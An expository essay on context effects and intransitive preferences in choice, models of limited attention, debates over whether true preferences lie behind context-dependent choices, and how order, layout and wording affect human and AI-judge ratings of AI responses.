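Psychologists have known for a long time that comparing options one attribute at a time can produce cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed this with what is called the additive difference model. A person takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. Option x is preferred to option y when

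φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0

Here x₁ is the subjective value of x on the first attribute, and each function φ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. A larger difference always counts for more, and reversing a difference reverses its effect.

With two attributes, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if the two functions are the same apart from a rescaling of the differences. This is enough because, when both attributes use the same function, the option with the larger advantage always wins, which is the same as comparing totals. With three or more attributes, every function must be a straight line.

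The attention model has nearly the same form, with φ(d) = d × exp(−5d) for a positive difference. But this function rises until d reaches 0.2 and then falls, which the additive difference model doesn't allow. The cycle above depends on the falling part. Both attributes used the same function, so if it had kept rising, the choices would have been transitive.

With three attributes, a cycle no longer needs the falling part. Let three flights have these scores for cheapness, speed and comfort:

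- P: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3
- Q: 0.3, 0.5, 0.4
- R: 0.4, 0.3, 0.5

Each flight's scores add up to 1.2, and no two flights differ by more than 0.2 on any attribute. Q is better than P by 0.1 on two attributes and worse by 0.2 on the third. With the same timing rule, the two small advantages together count for 0.121 and the large disadvantage for only 0.074, so Q beats P. Likewise, R beats Q and P beats R. If φ were linear, all three pairs would be tied.

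Tversky also produced cycles in real people's choices, using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, not as numbers, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky expected people to go by the prize when two gambles were close together in the series and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

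Tversky tested 18 students and invited back the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each saw every pair 20 times. Six showed cycles, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant preferred each gamble to the next in the series between 75% and 85% of the time, but preferred the last to the first 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

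These students were a selected group. When 36 others made the same choices in a single session, 13 met the selection criterion, while about six would have met it by flipping coins. With two other sets of gambles, which had larger gaps in probability or smaller gaps in prizes, only six and eight met it, so the cycles depended heavily on the spacing of the options. The students also seem to have ignored small differences in probability and noticed large ones, whereas the traveller in the calculation above pays close attention to small differences and little to large ones.

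Such cycles can also arise if someone's ranking varies from day to day. Suppose it is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB. That person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though each day's ranking is transitive. A violation of the triangle inequality would rule out such a mixture of rankings, and Tversky's first participant violated it by choosing the fourth gamble over the fifth 85% of the time, when two other pairs implied a limit of 70%. But each percentage comes from only 20 choices, so chance could account for a fair amount of that gap.

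Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence on intransitive preferences. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* reports that an additive difference model was a very good fit for most of the individual data sets it reviewed, and that many of them contained cycles of the predicted kind.

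The second paper also reports that many of the transitive patterns matched a rule that uses only one attribute. Someone who compares only prices will never produce a cycle. An analyst could mistake that person's consistent answers for a considered view about price, speed and comfort, when the person may never have looked at speed or comfort.

### What choices reveal when people overlook options

Economists have mostly studied a cruder kind of inattention, in which people miss whole options. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person has a fixed ranking but applies it only to the options they notice. Their one added restriction is that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which other options the person notices. A shopper who reads only the first page of search results satisfies this restriction, because removing a product from the second page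 doesn't change the first.

Suppose that removing an option changes the person's choice. They must have noticed that option, because otherwise they would have considered the same options as before and made the same choice. Since they noticed it and chose something else, they prefer their original choice to the removed option.

In the earlier example, the traveller picks A from two flights but picks B when a $560 version of B is added. Removing the $560 flight changes the choice, so the traveller must have noticed it and must prefer B to it. But the choices don't reveal whether the traveller prefers A or B. The traveller may prefer A but have overlooked it in the longer list, or may prefer B but have overlooked it in the shorter one.

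Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, extend this reasoning to people who notice different options on different occasions. The person still has one fixed ranking, and all the randomness in their choices comes from attention. Let μ(T | S) be the probability that someone who faces menu S considers exactly the options in T. The central assumption, called monotonic attention, is that

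μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without a)

for any option a that is in S but not in T. In other words, sets of options compete for attention, so removing an option from the menu can't make the person less likely to consider a set that never included it.

Under this assumption, if removing b from the menu makes the person less likely to choose a, then the person prefers a to b. Removing b can't reduce how often the person chooses a without considering b. So if a's share falls, the person must sometimes have considered b and chosen a over it. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that when choices from every possible menu are available, this rule and transitivity together give every conclusion about preferences that the assumption allows.

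The rule turns the attraction effect into evidence of preference. In the random attention model, if adding the $560 flight raises B's share, this breach of regularity is evidence that the person prefers B to the $560 flight. Such breaches are the only evidence the model can use. If adding an option never raises another option's share, every possible ranking fits the choices, because the person may have considered only the option they picked.

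Any choices consistent with random utility are also consistent with random attention. We therefore can't tell from such choices whether the person sees every option and has varying preferences, or has one ranking and varying attention.

Monotonic attention is a mild assumption, but it can fail. Cattaneo and colleagues mention the case where the chance of noticing a product depends on what else is on offer. A decoy might make its target stand out so much that some people consider only the target, and removing the decoy would then make people less likely to consider the target alone. The longer looks at targets in the gamble experiment are weak evidence for this, though noticing an option is different from looking at it for longer.

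### A perfect fit and the wrong ranking

Stronger assumptions about attention give more complete rankings, but the rankings can be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues give an example of an online customer who prefers product c to a and a to b. For 85% of searches, she uses an engine that lists b first, then a, then c. It shows her three results on a laptop (20% of all searches), two on a tablet (50%) and one on a phone (15%). For the other 15%, she uses an engine that shows her both a and c when both are available. If a is missing, it shows her only b when b is available, and if c is missing, it shows her only a. She always picks the best product she sees, which gives these shares:

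| Products available | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

An analyst might assume the logit attention model, in which every set of products has a fixed weight and the customer considers each available set with probability proportional to its weight. That model can reproduce all of these percentages exactly, but only with the ranking a, then b, then c, which puts her favourite product last.

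Monotonic attention alone supports the weaker but correct conclusion that she prefers a to b, because a's share drops from 50% to 15% when b is removed from the full menu. It does not determine where c ranks. An analyst who ignored attention and counted majorities in the three pairs would have got the whole ranking right, but only by luck, since a different engine could have hidden c in the pairs too.

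### What this means for pairwise judgements

The rule can't be applied to pairwise judgements alone. Removing one option from a pair leaves a single option, which the person is certain to choose, so its share can't fall. Under monotonic attention, pairwise judgements are compatible with every ranking, however large the majorities are.

Cattaneo and colleagues therefore suggest a further assumption for pairs, that the person considers both options often enough. The analyst picks a cut-off φ of at least 50% and infers a preference only when someone chooses an option more often than that. With a cut-off of 50%, the inference is valid if the person considers both options at least as often as they consider either one alone. With a cut-off of two-thirds, half as often is enough.

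Suppose annotators read both responses 40% of the time, and otherwise read only the one with neat headings and pick it. Suppose also that everyone who reads both prefers the plain response. The response with headings then wins 60% of the judgements. An analyst with a cut-off of 50% would wrongly infer that annotators prefer headings, because that cut-off is reliable only if they read both responses at least half the time. A cut-off of two-thirds is reliable if they read both at least a third of the time, which they do here, so the analyst would correctly draw no conclusion from 60%. But the judgements are the same whichever cut-off the analyst uses, so the analyst can't tell from them which one is safe.

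This safeguard also deals only with overlooked options. In the cycle calculated earlier, the traveller compares both flights every time and chooses C over A 75% of the time. An analyst using a 70% cut-off would conclude that the traveller prefers C, even though A has the higher total score. The error arises because the traveller spends too little time on how much cheaper A is.

### Limited attention to attributes

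A recent model puts limited attention on attributes instead of options. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, propose what they call the additive attention rule. On each attribute, the worst option on the menu gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. An option's probability of being chosen is

p = (sum over attributes of attention × points) / (number of attributes × total points per attribute)

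where attention to each attribute is a number between 0 and 1. The total is three points per attribute for two options and six for three. Any remaining probability goes to choosing nothing.

Suppose attention is 0.5 for price and 0.4 for speed. With only flights A and B available, the cheap flight A gets 23% and the fast flight B gets 22%. If we add a decoy that is slightly slower and slightly more expensive than B, B gains a point on both attributes because it beats the decoy on each. A gains a point only on price, because it is still the slowest. The shares become 18% for B and 16% for A, so their order reverses even though attention and the ranking of A and B on each attribute stay the same.

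This is only a weak form of the attraction effect. B overtakes A, but B's share falls from 22% to 18%, so regularity holds. Under this rule, adding a third option to a pair can never raise the share of either original option, so the rule can't explain cases in which the target's share rises.

The additive rule can't produce the compromise effect either, if that means making the middle option the most popular. On a compromise menu, the middle flight is second on both attributes and gets two points on each. One extreme gets three and one, and the other gets one and three. The middle flight's probability is therefore the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both, whatever the attention levels are. It can still gain slightly on one extreme when the other is added. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that a rule with diminishing returns to rank might produce both effects.

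They also prove that choices uniquely identify the attention levels and the ranking on each attribute. Separating attention from value this way requires unusual data, because the analyst has to observe people choosing on the basis of one attribute at a time, as when an online shop lets customers filter by a single feature. Ordinary pairwise judgements mix all the attributes together.

Even with such data, the name "attention" is an interpretation. In the model, attention to price is the probability that someone takes the only flight available when price is the only relevant attribute. If a traveller books that flight 60% of the time, attention to price is 0.6. The estimate would be the same whether the traveller reads prices carefully, cares a lot about money or simply wants to get away.

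## Whether a true preference lies behind context-dependent choices

The large red prices misled the traveller who would have paid more to get home sooner only if the traveller already put some value on the time and the layout kept the choice from reflecting it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires to set out the possible views. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". On the first view, a person reads off a preference with some error, like a body temperature. On the second, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, a preference doesn't exist until the person answers.

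Few people who have studied context effects believe that we know our preferences directly. The dispute is mostly about whether we have underlying preferences that we could be wrong about.

### Correcting choices for error

Many behavioural economists assume that people have stable preferences that context distorts, and try to work out what a person would have chosen without the distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) review this programme and argue against it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In the best-known version, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler count a choice as a mistake if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

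In a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, each attribute has a fixed weight that reflects its true worth to the consumer. The consumer gives extra weight to whichever attributes of an option differ most from the menu average. An analyst who accepts this account of the extra weight can remove it and, with enough choices, recover the fixed weights.

One reason to correct inconsistent preferences is to make decisions for someone who can't. Han Bleichrodt and co-workers imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They would fit a model that allows the patient to misweigh probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then remove both distortions and use the rest of the model to choose the treatment.

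The case for correction is strongest where an outside standard exists. Some energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call these choices mistakes. That is also reasonable in the experiments with rectangles and petrol, since one rectangle was larger and one offer was usually cheaper per litre. But nobody can measure whether eleven hours for $300 is better than eight hours for $500.

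Simonson defends stable preferences in a different way in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* He discovered the compromise effect and accepts that context matters. But he argues that much of the evidence for constructed preferences reflects a narrower problem: people find it hard to judge an attribute or a trade-off on its own, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A shopper who reads "medium" on a pillow learns that it falls between two others, but very little about how it will feel. Simonson thinks inherent preferences have more influence once people experience the product. He also thinks people can have such preferences about products that don't exist yet, because they are receptive to some features and not to others.

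According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, Simonson also complains that researchers have exaggerated the role of preference construction by choosing methods likely to produce it. Clear violations of random utility were rare in McCausland's experiment, which lends this complaint some support.

Bettman, Luce and Payne, who had long argued that consumers build their preferences as they need them, replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They find the word "inherent" unclear and point out that a constructed preference can also be stable. They add that context can affect how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This is the most damaging point for Simonson, because he relies on experience to reveal preferences that people already have. If a medium pillow feels soft after a week on a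 hard one, then sleeping on it doesn't reveal a context-free preference either.

### Two bets and two ways of asking

Slovic's main evidence for construction doesn't involve decoys at all. It comes from asking about the same two options in different ways. At the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

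- Safer bet: an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. An analyst would infer a tie from the choices alone, but a strong preference for the long shot from the prices alone.

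The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then designed experiments to address these objections, but the reversals remained.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later estimated that only 10% of reversals came from intransitive preferences. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people priced the long shot too high to fit their own choices. A price is in dollars, so naming one may draw attention to the dollar prizes. When researchers replaced the money with prizes like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. People who reversed also spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

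Someone who believes in a latent preference can reply that a predictable distortion can be corrected, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still measures temperature. But we know the thermometer's error because we have better thermometers. Slovic warns that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch between choice and price, and doesn't imply that the choice shows the true preference and the price is wrong.

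Preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have just picked one bet and stuck to it, since sticking to either would have avoided the penalties.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that correcting a mistake requires a correct answer, and that economists have given no reason to think people have one. In one of their examples, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of the valuations looks irrational, but we can't tell which from the difference between them.

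In their view, the usual approach treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has a complete ranking that doesn't depend on context, and the shell interferes with it. Economists describe the shell in detail, but they describe the agent's reasoning only by the errors it avoids.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but no limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how each option would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If that knowledge determines which is better, he will always choose the same one, regardless of the display. But it may not determine how to weigh health against pleasure, in which case he can choose whichever is more prominently displayed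 without making an error of reasoning.

If we insist that a rational being must have a complete ranking, the imaginary SuperReasoner would have to make up rankings to fill the gaps, and those would hardly be preferences hidden in Joe.

Their other example is a real expert. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, faced two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
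- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Savage chose the certain $500,000 in the first case and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which violates his own theory. He then redescribed the prizes as depending on numbered lottery tickets, which reduced both choices to the question of whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he changed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage had simply used a third inclination to overrule one of the first two. A different line of reflection might have led him to a different choice.

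The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they had also criticised, replied that we can correct some choices without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these ordinary facts that Joe cares more about health and appearance than about sweets, and would therefore prefer the fruit.

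In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to take the fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. We could ask Joe which setting brings out his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

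They also argue that psychologists can explain choices without latent preferences. To explain why a display changes what people buy, it is enough to explain how the display directs attention and how attention changes the weight of each attribute. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Likewise, the formula w₁t₁d₁ + w₂t₂d₂ predicts the same choices whether or not we regard w as the real preference and t as interference.

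This is convincing as a point about explanation, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues suggest that she may adjust the patient's answers to fit a consistent model and act on it, much as an economist mapping unemployment assigns a single address to someone with two homes. They object only if she claims that the model describes preferences that already existed in the patient's mind.

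Their argument shows that a complete, context-free ranking is an extra assumption, but not that nothing stable lies behind people's choices. Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, suggests that the mental states involved are often evaluations of particular aspects of the options, not overall rankings. Joe may care steadily about both health and cake without a settled view of how to weigh one against the other. A researcher could then learn a good deal about him, but a single score for the cake would partly reflect the cafeteria's influence.

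### Ranking only what choices never contradict

Economists have to give something up when choices depend on context, and *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that keep a context-free standard of welfare from those that give people's own choices the last word. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take the second approach. Roughly, their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the choices conflict, x and y stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide us simply because they are choices, so the rule needs no theory of what lies behind them.

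The rule doesn't rank flights A and B, because the traveller has chosen each of them when the other was available. It does rank B above the $560 flight, because the traveller never picks that flight when B is available. The attraction effect thus prevents the rule from ranking the target (B) against the competitor (A), which is the comparison we wanted, but preserves the undisputed ranking of the target above the decoy.

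One more choice can make the ranking intransitive. Suppose the traveller, offered only A and the $560 flight, takes the $560 flight because it is three hours faster. The traveller has then never chosen A when the $560 flight was available, so the $560 flight ranks above A. B ranks above the $560 flight, but B doesn't rank above A.

So the ranking needn't be transitive, but it can never run in a circle. If it did, we could offer the person every option in the circle at once. They would have to choose one of them, and a higher-ranked option would be sitting next to it, which the rule forbids. (This assumes that we know what the person would choose from every menu, including that one.)

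"Never" is also a demanding standard for real data. Suppose the traveller prefers B to the $560 flight but misreads the screen and picks the flight 3% of the time. After 20 choices, there is a 54% chance that B still ranks above the flight. After 100, the chance is 5%. So the rule tends to rank fewer pairs as the analyst collects more data. In the formal theory, the rule applies to what people are willing to choose, so a slip needn't count, but recorded clicks don't show which choices were slips. We could replace "never" with "less than 5% of the time", but then we would have to decide how much inconsistency to dismiss as noise.

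Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard choices that people made in confusing or manipulative situations. A ranks above B if we discard the choice from the three-flight list because the decoy was a trick, but B ranks above A if we discard the choice from the two-flight list because it gave the traveller too little to compare. When Bernheim and Rangel discuss people who choose differently in advance and on the day, they acknowledge that choice patterns alone can't resolve this kind of dispute over which choices to discard.

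### When the menu gives a reason

A menu can also change what someone has good reason to choose. The economist Amartya Sen made this point in the 1990s with the example of a dinner guest and a bowl of fruit. The guest politely takes nothing if only one apple is left, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding the second apple makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity even though the guest's choices are reasonable.

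Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves "an apple" and "nothing" unranked here, even though the guest's view is clear. We could fix this by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "one of two apples". But the same approach would turn flight B into "flight B next to a worse version of itself", and the attraction effect would no longer count as an inconsistency either. Bernheim and Rangel warn against including every feature of a situation in the option. If we did, no option would appear twice, and a choice in one situation would be no guide to any other. We need some reason to count the number of apples as part of what the guest cares about, and we can't get that reason from the choices alone.

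The menu can also contain information. The psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a diner who orders salmon, hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs, and switches to steak. A kitchen that can prepare frog legs can probably be trusted with a steak. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, turn this into a general theory of context effects. Suppose that in the diner's experience salmon turned out well 70% of the time at plain restaurants and steak 30%, and that the figures are the other way round at good ones. If p is the probability that this is a plain restaurant, the two dishes are worth

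salmon: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

steak: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

Adding frog legs to the menu lowers p, and steak scores higher than salmon when p is below one half. At p = 0.4, for example, salmon scores 0.46 and steak scores 0.54.

Their explanation of the attraction effect is similar. In an example with invented numbers, the traveller remembers A and B as equally acceptable when compared with each other, at 0.5 each, and B as much more acceptable when compared with the $560 flight, at 0.9. The three-flight list brings both memories to mind. If they count equally, B averages 0.7. A appears only in the first memory, so it stays at 0.5, and the traveller picks B.

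The diner's inference is sound if restaurants with frog legs really do cook better steak. The traveller's inference is weaker, because beating a bad flight counts in B's favour as much as beating a good one would. If the booking site added the $560 flight just to sell B, its presence isn't evidence about B. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that their explanations depend on what they assume about earlier comparisons, and describe the theory as a "formal container" for that evidence.

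They also point out that hummingbirds and slime moulds show context effects, and take this as a sign that the effects come from basic information processing. That may well be right. If it is, deriving a choice from Bayesian inference doesn't show that the chooser has a reason they would stand by, since a slime mould makes context-dependent choices without having any opinion about them.

Srivastava and Schrater prove that choices learned this way will still look like a stable ranking under three conditions. The person's past preferences between any two options must agree across contexts, these preferences must be transitive across contexts, and the person must have seen each option in a pair without the other equally often. Many laboratory experiments show people every option equally often, so the same people could look more consistent in the lab than when shopping.

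### The same choices from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the argument. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. If π is the behaviour, then

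p(R) = π

Their theorem is that for any behaviour π and any values R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore R and produce π regardless. So even if we knew what someone would do in every possible situation, their behaviour would still be compatible with any set of values.

That planner is rather silly, but more sensible ones cause the same trouble. Suppose the traveller's choices between A and B follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the two-flight list, B's score is 1 lower than A's, and the traveller picks B 27% of the time. When the $560 flight is added, B's score is 1 higher than A's, and B gets 73% of the choices between them. Each score gap is the sum of how much better the traveller thinks B is and how far the list pushes them towards B:

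| Interpretation | True value of B minus A | Push towards B, two flights | Push towards B, three flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third flight misleads the traveller | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| The third flight helps the traveller | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| The traveller has no preference | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In every row, the value and the push add up to −1 for two flights and +1 for three, so all three interpretations predict the same choices. We can add any number to the true value and subtract it from both pushes without changing a prediction. We therefore can't identify the true value by observing more choices from these two lists, or by adding a new list, which would have its own unknown push.

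Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Once a program describes the behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add a planner that ignores values, or to define the person's values as doing whatever they do. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes almost no extra code. Someone who wants B and pursues it competently acts like someone who hates B and reliably does the opposite of what they want.

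By contrast, a sensible account of a person has to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number should affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account will be longer than the silly ones, though they state this as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language. Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

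Their own answer is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The first row of the table follows from assuming that the list of two flights doesn't push the traveller either way, the second from assuming this about the list of three, and the third from assuming that the two lists push equally hard in opposite directions.

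Other kinds of evidence can help, but they don't remove the need for assumptions. If the traveller says they regret choosing B, that is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. It becomes evidence of their preference once we assume that people usually mean what they say. Eye movements could show that the traveller looked at price for longer when the $560 flight was on the list, but not whether the extra time distracted them or helped them judge the prices.

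Some inferences are still more doubtful than others. Hardly anyone would deny that travellers would rather pay $500 than $560 for the same flight, and inferring this takes only a very mild assumption. Inferring how many dollars an hour is worth to them takes a much stronger one.

### If a context effect persists

Suppose the traveller flies both routes for years and still switches to B whenever the $560 flight appears. Unfamiliarity with the flights would then no longer be a good explanation, though the experiments on experience don't establish that a standard attraction effect would last that long.

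That wouldn't settle whether the effect was an error, because some errors survive any amount of practice. In one visual illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them, and an energy customer can overpay for a decade. An economist who thinks the third flight distorts people's choices can conclude that the distortion is permanent.

Srivastava and Schrater treat persistent switching as evidence for their view. They predict that the traveller will go back to A every time the $560 flight disappears and return to B every time it reappears. If people were gradually discovering a stable preference, the switching should stop, but Srivastava and Schrater cite studies in which context effects kept recurring. This is evidence against gradual discovery but not against latent preferences in general, because a fixed preference with a fixed bias would also produce endless switching.

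Persistence doesn't show that people endorse the effect, either. The dinner guest will leave the last apple at every party and readily explain why, but the traveller may switch just as reliably without ever noticing that the $560 flight influenced the choice. For Bernheim and Rangel, the number of switches doesn't matter, because A and B became unranked the first time the choices conflicted.

To find out whether a lasting effect is part of a person's preference, we would need to know what they think of the effect once they understand it. People who learn that a decoy made them pick the smaller rectangle will presumably want to change their answer. The traveller might want to keep their choice or change it.

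Even that answer may not be final. When Slovic and Tversky argued with people about choices like Savage's, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. Robert Sugden has also argued that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. A travel agent could then have good reason to book flight B without knowing whether the traveller really prefers it.

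## How stable human judgements of AI outputs are

The traveller compared flights that each fit on one line of a screen. People who judge AI responses usually have more to read and less at stake, so context can affect their answers in more ways. Suppose an annotator is choosing the better of two replies to a question about back pain. Order, earlier items and fatigue can all affect the choice, as with any pairwise judgement. Headings and bullet points can also make a reply look better organised than it is. The choice may depend on whether the instructions ask which reply is more helpful or which one the annotator prefers. It can also depend on the other reply, since a cautious reply can seem sensible next to a reckless one but evasive next to a direct one.

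### Order, layout and rivals

Researchers can test for an order effect by showing a judge the same two responses in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports such a test for AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people. When judging relevance, the AI judges picked the first response in both orders about 18% of the time and the second response in both orders 3% of the time.

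Comparable tests on people are harder to find, but people can favour a position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. Because the pairs were identical, though, there was no difference in quality that could have outweighed position.

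Some observational evidence on layout comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records about 8,000 conversations between 1,500 recruited people and 21 language models. In each conversation, the person typed an opening message, got replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the person didn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two replies at every later turn.

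Among roughly 30,000 opening replies, those with a numbered or bulleted list scored 7 points higher than otherwise similar replies, and those with line breaks scored 11 points lower. Most lists contain line breaks, so the two differences partly offset each other. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 2.7 more points. These features and a few others, such as refusals, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The score differences may also reflect which models wrote the replies and how good those models were, rather than what people think of lists. Separating these explanations would require an experiment in which people see the same text with and without the list.

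PRISM participants rated each reply while the competing replies were also on the screen. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that people's ratings averaged 81.7 for the replies they chose and 54.1 for the others. An AI judge's scores for the same two groups differed by only about 5 points. Some of the 28-point gap is automatic, because people's own ratings helped decide which reply counted as chosen. The rest of the gap could mean that people exaggerate the differences between competing replies, or that they notice things the AI judge misses.

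A proper test of the attraction effect would show people two replies, and then the same two with a slightly worse copy of one. PRISM's opening screens could have included such a decoy, but Kirk and colleagues showed replies from randomly chosen models. So we can't learn from PRISM whether adding a worse copy makes the original reply more popular. The experiments with rectangles and laptops suggest that it sometimes would, but so many of those effects vanished or reversed that guessing the direction would be unwise.

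### Rating similar things twice

Researchers don't need an experiment to check whether a person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing data for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They reasoned that someone with a genuine preference should give similar ratings both times.

They used PRISM and a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). For the *PluriHarms* dataset, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about.

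To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. Identical prompts score 1. They required a score of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted one person's ratings of two similar prompts as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more.

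| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs studied closely differed by an average of only 35. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. The average gap and the median annotator's rate may come from that pool.

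A bigger problem is that the method matches prompts but not responses. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65. In about half of the pairs, then, the person was rating two different answers to the same question, and liking one more than the other is not inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. All 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the two prompts in four of those pairs to get different ratings. In one of the four, one prompt asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 online and the other asks the same about teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. Of the 392 pairs of ratings for these four prompt pairs, only 31 differed by more than 15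 points in the opposite direction.

The researchers judged the other three pairs to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average rating of each version | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

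Across these three pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. This is the best evidence in the paper that wording affects judgements, though the effect differed between the two less innocent requests. Individuals changed their ratings of the app request in both directions while the averages stayed about the same, so averaging over a large group would cancel out the effect. The average for the reactor request moved by 15 points, and recruiting more annotators wouldn't change that.

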